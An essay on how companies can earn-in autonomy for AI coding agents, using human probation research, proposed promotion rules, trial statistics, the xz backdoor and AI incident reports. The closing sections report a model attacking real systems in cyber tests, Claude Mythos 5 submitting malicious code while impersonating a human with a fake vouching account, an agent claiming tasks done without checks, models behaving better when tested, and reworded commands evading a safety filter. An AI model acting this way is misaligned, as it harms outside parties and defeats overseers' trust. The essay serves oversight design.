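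*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn et al., 2018) reports a randomized trial with 22 senior doctors at a Boston hospital, which did not show that closer supervision of trainees reduces medical errors. The senior doctors either joined the trainees' daily rounds for patients already in the hospital or stayed away but remained available. There were 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days when they joined and 107.6 when they stayed away, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The most junior doctors spoke less when the senior doctor was there, and trainees felt less independent.

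Errors were 15% lower with closer supervision, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It also compared two fairly safe arrangements, so it doesn't suggest that hospitals could leave beginners alone. But it is a reason not to assume that an extra supervisor prevents harm just because requiring one sounds careful.

### How fast employers learn what a worker can do

A trial helps only if the organization learns something from it. Economists have tried to measure how fast employers learn about their workers. They can't see what employers believe, so they look for information about workers that employers don't have.

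*Learning and Wage Dynamics* (Farber and Gibbons, 1996) used a long-running survey of young Americans that included an aptitude test whose results employers generally didn't see. As workers gained experience, their pay increasingly reflected their scores beyond what their diplomas suggested, which wouldn't happen if employers judged them only by their diplomas. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) found that the effect of schooling on pay also shrank with experience. Employers seem to rely on credentials at first and gradually replace them with what they see of the worker.

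Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimated that employers' initial errors about a worker's productivity fall by half within three years. In his model, each year of work gives employers one more equally noisy measurement. If half the error remains after three years, the share left after *x* years is

3 / (3 + *x*)

A quarter of the error is left after nine years and a tenth after 27. Each halving takes longer than the one before because each new measurement adds less as the record grows.

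Three years may be too pessimistic for engineers. In *Beyond Signaling and Human Capital*, Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo (2010) found that employers learned the ability of workers with only a high school education gradually, but paid college graduates according to their ability almost from the start. Employers may be able to infer ability from graduates' grades, subjects and colleges. Pay can also lag behind what a manager knows, since a manager may spot a weak engineer within a month but not act until the annual review.

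An agent could supply measurements much faster than a person can. If a company could learn as much from 300 tasks as from three years of a person's work, an agent might finish those tasks in a week. The tasks would have to be varied, because 300 near-identical library upgrades are much closer to one measurement than to 300, and someone would have to check the work properly.

In *Employer Learning, Productivity, and the Earnings Distribution*, Kahn and Lange (2014) studied 20 years of pay and performance ratings at one large firm. They concluded that workers' productivity keeps changing, so the employer has to keep learning about it. Old ratings gradually lose their value. An agent's ratings lose theirs all at once when a vendor replaces its model, and the company may not notice if the product keeps the same name.

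### How long new engineers take to become productive

In *Developer Fluency*, Zhou and Mockus (2010) report that the number of tasks a new developer completed per month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized software projects, and after up to 12 months in a large one. But when they adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising at the end of the three years they measured. Developers also kept moving to tasks that mattered more to customers, the wider system and the project's future.

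A manager who looked only at completed tasks would have thought that these engineers stopped improving after a year. Task counts are even less informative for an agent, which may reach full speed on its first day but still lack knowledge that takes people years to pick up, such as why a strange piece of code must stay as it is. The agent may still lack that knowledge on its thousandth task unless someone writes it down where the agent can find it.

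### What a good standing gets a contributor

Once people have built a reputation, colleagues treat their work differently. In *Impact of Developer Reputation on Code Review Outcomes in OSS Projects*, Bosu and Carver (2014) used code review records from eight open-source projects to separate central developers from peripheral ones, based on whom they worked with. Central developers got their first response sooner and were more likely to have their changes accepted. Peripheral developers could wait 2 to 19 times as long for a review to finish, or 12 to 96 hours longer.

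This could be favouritism, or the central developers could write better code. The study can't fully separate the two, and it assumes that developers who are central to the network have good reputations. Hiding authors' names could help, but when Murphy-Hill and colleagues tried this with 300 engineers and 5,217 reviews at Google, reviewers could often guess who had written the code (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, 2021).

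An agent's reputation can also distort its correction rate during a trial, because reviewers may look less closely at its work if they trust it. Companies can hide an agent's past record from reviewers more easily than Google could hide its engineers' identities, because reviewers usually haven't worked with an agent for years and learned its habits. Mixing several agents' work in the same queue would also help.

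In *Entering the Circle of Trust*, Sinha, Mani and Sinha (2011) studied how people get commit rights, which let them change a project's shared code directly. They used the code and bug records of the Eclipse projects, which make programming tools. Most often, new committers had first contributed without commit rights, for example by submitting bug fixes through other people. Their employer also mattered, though less. The findings don't show whether committers with longer records did less damage afterwards. Nobody can see how rejected candidates would have done, because they didn't get commit rights.

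### Why managers delegate

Managers also delegate for reasons other than skill. *Determinants of Delegation and Consultation by Managers* (Yukl and Fu, 1999) found that managers delegated more to subordinates who were competent, shared the manager's objectives, had worked for the manager longer, were supervisors themselves, and got on well with the manager.

Some of these reasons are sensible. It makes sense to consider objectives separately from competence, because a very capable subordinate with different objectives may do the wrong thing very well. But how well a subordinate gets on with the boss is weak evidence of how often they make serious mistakes, such as breaking a database. Delegation could also lead to competence and a good relationship with the boss, since it gives the subordinate a chance to develop both.

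I expect people's liking for an agent to be a bigger problem than managers think. An agent that answers politely and explains itself fluently may seem to share its user's objectives. A company can limit this effect by having someone who hasn't worked with the agent review its record before a promotion.

### The Peter Principle

In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed, half as a joke, that when employers promote whoever is best at their current job, people rise until they reach a job they can't do, and then stay there.

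*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) uses data on sales workers at 131 firms. Better salespeople were more likely to become managers, but among those promoted, the ones with the strongest sales records made worse managers, judged by how their subordinates' sales changed. Workers who had shared more of their sales with colleagues tended to do better as managers, but the firms gave this too little weight in promotion decisions.

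That result compares new managers who were star salespeople, and may have been promoted for their sales alone, with mediocre ones who needed some other strength to get promoted. It therefore doesn't mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager. It does show that the firms put too much weight on sales if their only aim was to get good managers. But they may also have promoted stars because the hope of promotion motivates the whole sales force, and Benson and colleagues can't rule out that this motivation is worth having worse managers.

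Edward Lazear gave a different explanation in *The Peter Principle: A Theory of Decline* (2004). Top performers owe some of their record to luck that doesn't last, so their performance should fall on average after promotion, even if the new job needs the same skills. Luck alone would make sales records a weak predictor of performance as a manager, but it wouldn't explain why the top salespeople did worse than other new managers.

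Promoting one agent doesn't encourage others to work harder, so a company has no reason to accept a poor match between an agent's record and its new task. The match is still easy to get wrong. Approving other agents' changes is a different task from writing code, even though it seems like the natural next step for an agent that codes well, as it is for engineers. If the correlation between the two skills across agents were 0.3, an agent two standard deviations above average at writing code would be expected to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average at reviewing it, which is roughly the top 27% rather than the top 2%.

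Kubernetes reduces this risk by letting people try the next job before they hold it. Members can comment on other people's changes before their reviews count officially, and they must lead at least five reviews before becoming reviewers. People who want to take a turn sorting incoming problem reports for the documentation must already be doing it informally. A company can do the same with an agent by recording its verdicts on code changes for a month, without acting on them, and comparing them with what human reviewers found.

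### What carries over to agents

Limiting rights to one area is the easiest practice to apply to agents. A company can list an agent as a reviewer for one directory in the same kind of file that Kubernetes uses for people, and existing software will enforce that limit.

Companies can also require sponsors for agents, with some changes. Kubernetes asks for sponsors from different companies so that one employer can't fill the project with its own staff. The team that uses an agent has a similar conflict of interest, because promoting the agent means less reviewing for that team. At least one sponsor should therefore come from a team that would have to deal with the agent's mistakes. Someone who sponsors a new contributor also risks some reputation on a bad recommendation. A company could create a similar risk for an agent's sponsor by making that person responsible for reviewing the agent's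 work again if it fails.

Companies can use counts of past work to decide how far to trust an agent, if they count corrections as well as completed tasks and keep separate counts for each task class. Expiring permissions also makes sense for agents, but for a different reason than for people. Kubernetes removes inactive people because they no longer know the current state of the project. An agent can reread the code in minutes, so its knowledge may be current even when its track record is old. A change of model, tools or instructions is a better reason to expire an agent's permissions than a year without activity, although unused permissions should still lapse.

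The minimum waiting periods work only because people work slowly. Three months with a human contributor will usually include some variety, a few disagreements and perhaps a failed release. An agent can produce 30 pull requests in an afternoon, before any slow-developing fault has appeared. The company therefore needs to set both a minimum number of pull requests and a minimum period long enough for bad decisions to come to light. A slow trial also makes good behaviour a burden for a person who plans to misbehave later, but waiting is no burden to an agent.

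Human engineers also have the advantage of references. A former manager can describe how an engineer behaved over several years, and much of that will still be true in the next job. An agent's good record at another company may come from different tools, narrower permissions or more careful reviewers. That record is worth asking about, but it should shorten the new trial rather than replace it.

When a company puts new employees on trial, each person builds one record. Ten copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools can reasonably share a record, which makes the trial faster. A serious failure by one copy should then count against all ten. If the company gives one copy a new tool, that copy needs a record of its own.

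Agents offer a chance to test whether a longer trial reduces harm, which these organizations mostly haven't done. A company could choose 20 similar, low-risk task classes and randomly split them into two groups of ten. It would promote the agent after 20 reviewed tasks in each class in the first group and after 100 in each class in the second, then compare the damage over the next six months. This would be hard to do with human engineers, who would question why a colleague with the same record had been promoted first.

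## How much evidence a promotion needs, and when it should lapse

A company that promotes an agent after 20 or 100 reviewed tasks needs a reason for choosing that number. Open-source projects don't give reasons for their own thresholds. Several recent proposals set conditions specifically for AI agents, and a short calculation shows how much evidence is needed to meet them.

### Four published promotion rules

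*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level for each skill. The agent starts by observing people at work. It moves on to practice drafts, then to drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally to acting alone under monitoring.

The first step up needs only a person's authorization after an observation period. For later promotions, software groups the agent's outputs into successive windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate, ρ(*W*), for each window *W*. The agent moves up after window *t* only if all of these hold:

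- ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋₃), so the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ, so the rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- A large enough share of the outputs gets an acceptable score, if the company has a validated automatic scorer.
- A person has recorded their approval.

Software lowers the agent's level without needing approval when the correction rate passes another limit, or when the work looks too different from what the agent has handled before. To regain the level, the agent must meet every condition again and get a new approval.

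An agent that never needs correcting can't meet the first condition, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Meanwhile, an agent that isn't improving may pass by luck. If its underlying correction rate stays at 2% and each window has 50 outputs, the later window will have fewer corrections about 35% of the time. Over three separate comparisons, the agent has a 72% chance of passing at least once. The fixed limit is therefore the more useful condition, but Weber and Taneja don't suggest a value for it or for the window size.

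Weber and Taneja's pilot didn't test the promotion rule. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another rated the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had turned a professional's material into guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 with a different method of combining drafts. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals, and the answers were rated before any person checked them.

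Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, do set numbers, for agents that help test and release software:

| Promotion | Condition |
|---|---|
| From recommending to acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions |
| To acting alone within narrow limits, such as withdrawing a release that gets at most 20% of traffic | 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions |
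| To acting alone more widely, with a kill switch and continuous audit | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments |

They don't explain how they chose these numbers. Their eight-week case study stopped at the third of the four levels, so they never applied the last condition. They describe the results as "production-like but anonymized/simulated", and the figures in their table differ from those in the text. People overrode 12.6% of the agent's decisions according to the table and 14.3% according to the text. These figures imply agreement of about 87% and 86%, both too low for the level the agent reached, unless agreement was higher during the weeks that counted toward promotion.

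*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes promoting agents when independent evidence supports their claims to have finished tasks. An agent could hand back edits without step-by-step approval if every claim had been checked or carried a visible warning. Several agents could build on each other's work only if at least 95% of their claims had been checked. Merging and deploying unattended would also require tests with known right answers.

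These levels are only proposals, but Khan and Kumar K S measured how far one agent was from meeting them. In 45 sessions by a single developer, the agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files. It had run no check between the edit and the claim for 186 of them, so only 42% had evidence, compared with the proposed 95%. Even 42% overstates the evidence, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed.

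*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) defines an agent's authority as many separate permissions and limits instead of a single ladder. They cover which actions the agent may take, on what, up to what value, with whose approval and until when. The owner sets a ceiling on all of them. Any change that lets the agent do something new must meet the promotion policy, even if the agent loses other rights at the same time. A trading agent might earn the right to make small trades in a few widely traded investments while still being barred from borrowing money.

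| Scheme | Tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Ways to raise the quality of an AI model's answers | The promotion and demotion rules |
| Baqar and colleagues | The first three levels, with partly simulated results | The last promotion |
| Khan and Kumar K S | How often one developer's agent checked its work | All the promotion conditions |
| Shajari | Removing and restoring permissions in simulated trading | Earning new permissions |

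None of this shows that agents promoted under these rules cause less harm than agents promoted some other way.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an agent fails a fraction *f* of its tasks, and each failure is independent of the others. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

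*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Robotics researchers use the same calculation, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives the results for 20 and 50 trials in this table:

| Tasks with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An agent with 100 clean deployments may be nearly perfect, but an agent that fails in 3% of deployments would also produce that record about one time in 20. The company can't tell from the record which of the two it has, so the bound shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often the agent fails.

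Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this calculation to criticize the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. In their system, the company chooses the failure rate it will accept, and that rate determines how many approvals the agent needs. This seems better than picking a round number and finding out later what failure rate it allows.

The thresholds set by Baqar and colleagues allow some failures, so the bounds on the error rate are looser. An agent that just meets the first condition, with 26 correct decisions out of 30, could still be wrong as much as 28% of the time. The bound is 20% for 45 agreements out of 50, and 10% for 95 successes out of 100. Even if an agent meets the requirement of no policy violations in its last 100 deployments, its true violation rate could be as high as 3%.

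A loose bound does little harm at the first promotion, because a person still approves every action. It matters more at the last promotion, but even there the agent should be compared with what happens without it. In the case study, either 8.5% or 9.8% of software changes failed before the agent was introduced (the table and the text disagree), so a 10% failure rate might have been hardly worse than normal.

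The number of clean tasks a company should require depends on the cost of a failure. Under the earlier example's limit of $10 in average loss per task, failures that cost $200 can occur in at most 5% of tasks, and the company needs 59 clean tasks. If a failure costs $10,000, the maximum rate is 0.1%, and the company needs 2,995. At 20 tasks a week, the first trial lasts three weeks and the second nearly three years.

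Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes that a local record can't justify more autonomy for some actions, even if every outcome has been clean. Failures of these actions are too rare and too serious for any realistic trial to measure, so a company has to make them less harmful or keep a person in charge.

### Allowing for some failures

A rule that tolerates no failures also rejects good agents. An agent that fails 0.2% of the time is comfortably under a 1% limit, but it has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 299 tasks. A longer trial can afford to forgive one or two:

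| Tasks in the trial | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate passes | Chance that an agent with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) shows the same pattern for a looser standard. Establishing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

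The company has to choose a row before the trial begins. If it plans 299 tasks but extends the trial to 473 after seeing one failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Restarting the count after every failure is much worse. An agent that fails 1.5% of the time will, on average, produce a clean run of 299 within about 6,000 tasks. Ten copies that each do 20 tasks a day would complete that many in a month. Letting an agent repeat a trial creates the same problem. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 6% chance of reaching 95 successes in 100 deployments, but a 45% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

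A company that wants to stop testing as soon as it has enough evidence needs a method designed for that. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes one that bounds the chance of meeting a failure that hasn't come up before. The method updates this bound as testing goes on and controls the risk of stopping too early. In its simplest form, it assumes that test cases are independent draws from the same source.

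### What makes a record look better than it is

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose an agent completes 300 updates without a failure, but they involve only 15 software libraries, each updated in 20 places. If an update that works in one place works in all of them, the company has 15 independent results, not 300, and the bound is 18% instead of 1%. Usually the results will be only partly dependent, and the bound will be somewhere between the two.

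Repeated attempts at one task have a similar weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating them as independent trials when reading AI companies' published results. It also notes that a reported failure rate of "0%" means little without the number of attempts.

Easy tasks inflate a record too. If 290 of the 300 updates were trivial, the company has only ten results for difficult updates, and the bound for those is 26%. People who assign the work can cause this unintentionally, since they naturally give a new agent the safest jobs.

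Tasks with faults that reviewers miss also count as successes. If reviewers notice only 40% of faults, the company needs 748 tasks with no detected faults to show a failure rate below 1%.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the company counts as a success. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query an agent writes, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would make the same mistake every time if it worked alone. Jarmak also recommends keeping rejected and timed-out proposals in the record, because a count of completed actions leaves out many failures.

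The 3/*n* bound is therefore a best case. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical guarantees for tasks with many steps depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

### When a record stops applying

Shajari distinguishes between whether old evidence is still valid and whether it still applies. A test of last month's agent remains an accurate record of that agent, but if the company has since replaced the model, it may provide little information about the current agent.

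| Change | Why the old record may not apply | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The same request may lead to different actions | Review all work again and re-test |
| New instructions | An agent told to finish faster may skip checks | Re-test the tasks the instructions affect |
| New tool | The agent can make mistakes that were impossible before | Start a new record for tasks that use the tool |
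| New kind of task | The record contains nothing like it | Start at the lowest level |
| Weaker safeguards | The agent may have relied on tests that someone has since deleted | Restore the tests or re-test without them |
| Worse results | Recent evidence contradicts the old record | Demote first, then investigate |

Shajari tested a case in which the market changed but the agent didn't. A simulated trading agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 in normal conditions. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the software limited it to proposing practice orders of up to $1,000, which required human approval. The agent regained its earlier permissions when the market returned to normal.

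In another test, someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard, and the agent kept all its permissions. A company needs this selectivity, because an agent that lost its record after every small change would never stay promoted for long. But the software can detect changes only to the dependencies that people have listed. If a company never wrote down that its agent relied on a slow set of tests, it won't get a warning when an engineer removes them.

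### Whether a new model inherits the old one's record

Suppose an engineer who has earned the right to merge code leaves, and the replacement gets the same job title, computer and written instructions. Few managers would also credit the new engineer with the old one's record, even if the new one had better qualifications. When a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, the account, tools and instructions stay the same, so people can easily forget that a different model is now making the decisions.

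The comparison is a little unfair to the new model. It often comes from the same developer as the old one and may have had similar training, whereas the two engineers may have nothing in common. The company can also have the new model redo hundreds of its predecessor's tasks in a test copy of its systems before giving it access to the live ones.

A new version with better average results can still do more damage, though. Suppose the old version got five of 1,000 updates wrong, and the company's tests caught all five. The new version gets only three wrong, but the tests miss all three.

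If an agent must restart its trial with each new version, it may never finish one. At 20 tasks a week, a 299-task trial takes 15 weeks, which is too long if the vendor releases a new version every three months.

A company can compromise by giving the old record partial credit. If it counts each old task as a quarter of a new one, 400 clean tasks under the old version count as 100, and the new version needs 199 more to reach 299. The fraction is a judgement that the company should base on how earlier updates turned out. A larger fraction may be reasonable if the last three updates hardly changed the agent's results on old tasks, but the old record should count for little if one of them caused serious trouble.

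Khan and Kumar K S recommend rerunning the same tasks whenever the model changes, though their prototype doesn't do this yet. The company has to hide the original solutions during the test, or the new model may find them in the code history and copy them.

### Promoting every copy at once

When a company promotes an agent, every copy with the same model, instructions and tools normally gets the same permission, whereas a human engineer's promotion applies only to that engineer. The copies normally also share any misunderstanding the trial failed to expose.

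Suppose 40 engineers each look after one code repository, and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading a new rule. On average two of them will misread it, and there is practically no chance that all 40 will. Now suppose 40 copies of an agent do the work instead, and they all read the rule the same way. There is a 5% chance that they all misread it and every repository needs repair, and a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong.

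The average is two damaged repositories for both the engineers and the agents, but the worst case is very different. A team that can repair five repositories a day would fix the engineers' mistakes by the evening but would need eight days to fix the agents'.

In practice, copies of an agent don't behave identically, because their outputs vary and they work on different code. Engineers who learned from the same faulty manual may also make the same mistake. Still, a company should expect copies to share mistakes much more often than people do.

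It can limit the damage by promoting the agent in stages, for example in two repositories for a week, then in ten, then in all 40. This exposes faults that appear within days, but not a poor design choice that causes trouble six months later.

### How quickly to demote

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, makes promotion slow and demotion fast. An agent is demoted immediately if it makes a critical error, if its error rate exceeds the limit for two periods in a row, or if there are too few people to check its work. Any team member can demote the agent without formal approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a scheme for running computer networks, reviews an agent's level when people repeatedly override the agent.

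Different thresholds for promotion and demotion make sense because demoting a good agent wastes some reviewer time, while leaving a bad one in place can harm customers. However, there is little evidence for particular threshold values. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) also uses different thresholds for raising and lowering authority, but it tests them only in simulation, with values its designers chose.

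A company can at least calculate how often its rule would get things wrong. Suppose it looks at batches of 50 tasks. This table compares an agent that still fails 1% of the time with one that has worsened to 10%:

| Demote after | Chance of demoting the 1% agent | Chance of demoting the 10% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in a batch | 9% | 97% |
| 3 failures in a batch | 1.4% | 89% |

For mistakes that are easy to fix, three failures seems a reasonable threshold for demotion. At that threshold, the good agent would lose its level about once every 70 batches. For a mistake such as deleting customer data, one failure should be enough.

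### Actions that no record unlocks

Some actions should need approval no matter how good the agent's record is. Jarmak calls this a permanent approval floor and applies it to actions that are irreversible or could do very wide damage. Baqar and colleagues always block a release with a critical security flaw and require human approval for destructive operations.

Taneja and Weber's software sorts actions into 33 classes by severity, and 13 of those classes can never become automatic. They tested it with 53 sets of instructions that a public registry had cleared as safe for agents to follow. In 23 cases, the agent tried to take one of the permanently restricted actions, and the software stopped it every time.

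The instructions weren't necessarily malicious. An ordinary installer may download a script and run it, but many companies wouldn't let an agent do that unattended.

The software is also easy to get around. When Taneja and Weber reworded dangerous commands in eight ways, the software recognized an average of 52% of them. It missed every case in which the agent downloaded a script with one command and ran it with another. So a company can't rely only on reading an agent's commands, and should also withhold the credentials that the restricted actions require.

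### An agent that updates software libraries

Here is how these rules might work for a company with 40 code repositories and an agent that updates the outside libraries they depend on. The company and its numbers are invented.

Library versions often have three numbers, such as 4.2.1. A change in the last number usually means a bug fix, while a change in the first means existing code may stop working. The company therefore creates two task classes, bug-fix updates and major updates. A bad bug-fix update costs about $300 to find and undo. The company accepts an average loss of $3 per update, so it needs a failure rate below 1%.

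During the trial, the agent drafts updates and a person reviews each one. The company decides in advance to require 473 bug-fix updates with at most one failure for promotion. It counts each library release once, even if the agent installs it in 20 repositories. A failure is any update that a reviewer has to change or that someone undoes within 30 days.

At 40 releases a week, the trial takes 12 weeks, plus 30 days for late problems to appear. The agent has one failure and passes. Over the same period, reviewers correct four of its 22 major updates.

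The head of infrastructure and an engineer from the on-call team approve a promotion for bug-fix updates only. The agent may now merge these updates itself once the tests pass, at first in two repositories, and reviewers check a random sample. Major updates remain drafts.

Five months later, the vendor replaces the model. The company's software records the model version with every task, and it withdraws the agent's permission to merge as soon as the version changes. The agent has done nothing wrong, but nobody knows yet whether its record applies to the new model.

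The company first has the new version of the agent redo 60 old updates in a test copy, including the one that failed and those that reviewers found hardest. In four of them, the agent removes a version limit that an engineer had set to avoid a known bug. The old agent had always left these limits alone. The company adds a check that rejects any such change unless a person approves it.

The re-test then covers 150 new bug-fix updates, allows no failures, and takes less than four weeks. A clean result rules out only failure rates above 2%, a weaker standard than the original, so the company compensates by reducing the cost of failures. It now sends each release to ten repositories and waits a day before sending it to the other 30. If this cuts the average cost of a failure from $300 to $150, a 2% failure rate still costs $3 per update.

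The agent passes and gets its permission back, but reviewers keep checking every update after it merges until the new version has 299 clean updates. The company then drops the one-day wait. A failure before then sends the agent back to drafts.

At every stage, the agent needs a person's approval to:

- add a library the company has never used, since installing it may run a stranger's code
- update the libraries that handle logins and payments
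- change the tests and checks that decide whether its own updates pass
- change any credentials or permissions, including its own
- delete a package that other teams use

The second rule can leave customers exposed for longer, because some updates to a login library fix security holes that attackers already know about. The company therefore lets the on-call engineer approve those updates at night, and has the agent send an alert as soon as one is ready.

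## Whether good conduct on trial continues after promotion

An agent that completes 473 library updates with one failure has shown that it can update libraries. Whether it follows its instructions, reports its work truthfully and leaves other people's systems alone is a separate question of conduct. The company collects evidence during the trial, while somebody is checking the agent, and then checks it less after promotion. It is therefore using behaviour under close checking to predict behaviour under lighter checking.

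### Absence from work at an Italian bank

Ichino and Riphahn (2001), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, measured how human staff behave after a trial period ends. They followed 858 white-collar workers for a year, all hired by a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss these workers at will for the first 12 weeks, after which they had full protection against dismissal.

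The number of days absent per week more than doubled once employment protection began. In the version Ichino and Riphahn published in 2005, the effect is clearest among the 545 men.

The same people worked under both sets of rules, so the bank can't have caused the change by hiring differently. The rise in absence was also sudden. Ichino and Riphahn point out that it would have been gradual if new staff were relaxing as they learned how much absence their colleagues get away with. Since everyone gained protection after the same length of service, the study depends heavily on the rise being sudden. *Absenteeism and Employment Protection* reports two other case studies that link absence to job security.

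Some of the extra absence may not have been misconduct. An employee who came to work with flu in week 10 to make a good impression and stayed home with flu in week 14 arguably behaved better the second time. Still, a manager who used the first 12 weeks to predict later absence would have expected less than half of the absence that followed. A longer probation would have made the manager more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

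### Career concerns

People behave well partly because their future pay and reputation depend on it. Economists call this motive career concerns, and Bengt Holmström gave the standard account of it in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In his model, nobody knows a worker's ability at the start, including the worker. Each year employers see only the total of

*output* = *ability* + *effort* + *luck*

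and they set next year's pay at what they expect the worker to produce. Extra effort this year looks like ability, so it raises later pay even if there is no bonus. Employers know this and allow for it. The effort doesn't fool them, but a worker who slackened would look less able than they really were.

The motive weakens as the record grows. At the speed of learning that Lange estimated, a surprisingly good first year moves the employer's estimate by a quarter of the surprise, while a similar 17th year moves it by a twentieth. Career concerns therefore predict a slow decline in effort, which doesn't explain the jump at the bank, where the threat of dismissal ended on a known date.

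They also work only on someone who expects to have a future under the same name.

### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is free software for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the maintenance. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first, harmless change in October 2021. Over the following months, several other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. They were probably part of the same scheme. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes directly, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

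In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let anyone with a particular key run commands on affected computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about a month later while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems.

The good behaviour had lasted 28 months, including about 14 with direct access to the code. Kubernetes, by comparison, lets a contributor become an approver after six months.

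A count of good contributions couldn't have exposed the saboteur's plan, because it measured skill and diligence, which a saboteur also needs. Most of the contributions were good, and a careful reviewer would have been right to accept them.

A trial can even slightly increase the proportion of saboteurs among the contributors who remain. Suppose one contributor in 1,000 is a saboteur who always passes the trial, while only 60% of honest contributors avoid the mistakes that would fail them. About one in 600 of those who pass is then a saboteur. If a stricter trial passes only 20% of honest contributors, the proportion rises to about one in 200.

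A sponsor wouldn't necessarily have helped either, since Collin had worked with Jia Tan for about a year before sharing control. A rule that a second person must build and check every release would have had a better chance, because it applies even to people everyone trusts.

### Whether a ladder can motivate an agent

An agent has no pay packet to protect and no false name to discard, so the human evidence may not apply to it. The argument for treating agents differently runs as follows:

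1. A career ladder selects people who already do good work, and it also motivates people by giving them something to gain or lose.
2. An agent has no pay, career or reputation of its own, so it has nothing to gain or lose from the ladder.
3. Only selection is left. A trial can reveal how an agent tends to behave, but it can't make the agent behave better.

If this is right, an agent's record might predict its later conduct better than a person's does. The bank's workers had a reason to turn up in week 12 that they no longer had in week 13. An agent with nothing at stake in either week has no such reason to change its conduct.

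The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of the employer's ladder but leaves out training. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others, and a model rewarded for finishing tasks may keep pushing to finish them at a company that offers it nothing for doing so. These tendencies act somewhat like incentives, but the employer can't adjust them by offering or withholding a promotion. A model may also have learned to behave especially well in situations that resemble tests, so its conduct could change after a trial even if it gives no thought to a career.

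Selection can be much more informative with agents than with people, although the third premise makes it sound like a weak leftover option. Researchers can return a model to the same situation as often as they like and change one fact to see whether it does the same thing again, which no employer can do with a clerk. They can also examine the activity inside the model.

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined several incidents in which its models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized the target was real. On a person's record, this would look like good judgement. But when Anthropic reran from points in the transcript, the model carried on attacking most of the time, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

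### Claude Mythos 5 in the AISI test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published a more extensive set of replays of a July 2026 test, which measured how well models could break into a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests with internet access and without some safety filters to see how much the models could do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

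Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the worst run. The instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended route. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first, and when they failed, it submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It emailed the maintainers while posing as a human and used a second fake account to vouch for the change, much as other accounts had pressured Collin. The maintainers didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

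In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before the model submitted the code, when it was working from a summary of what it had done so far. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they let the model continue with a simulated internet, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

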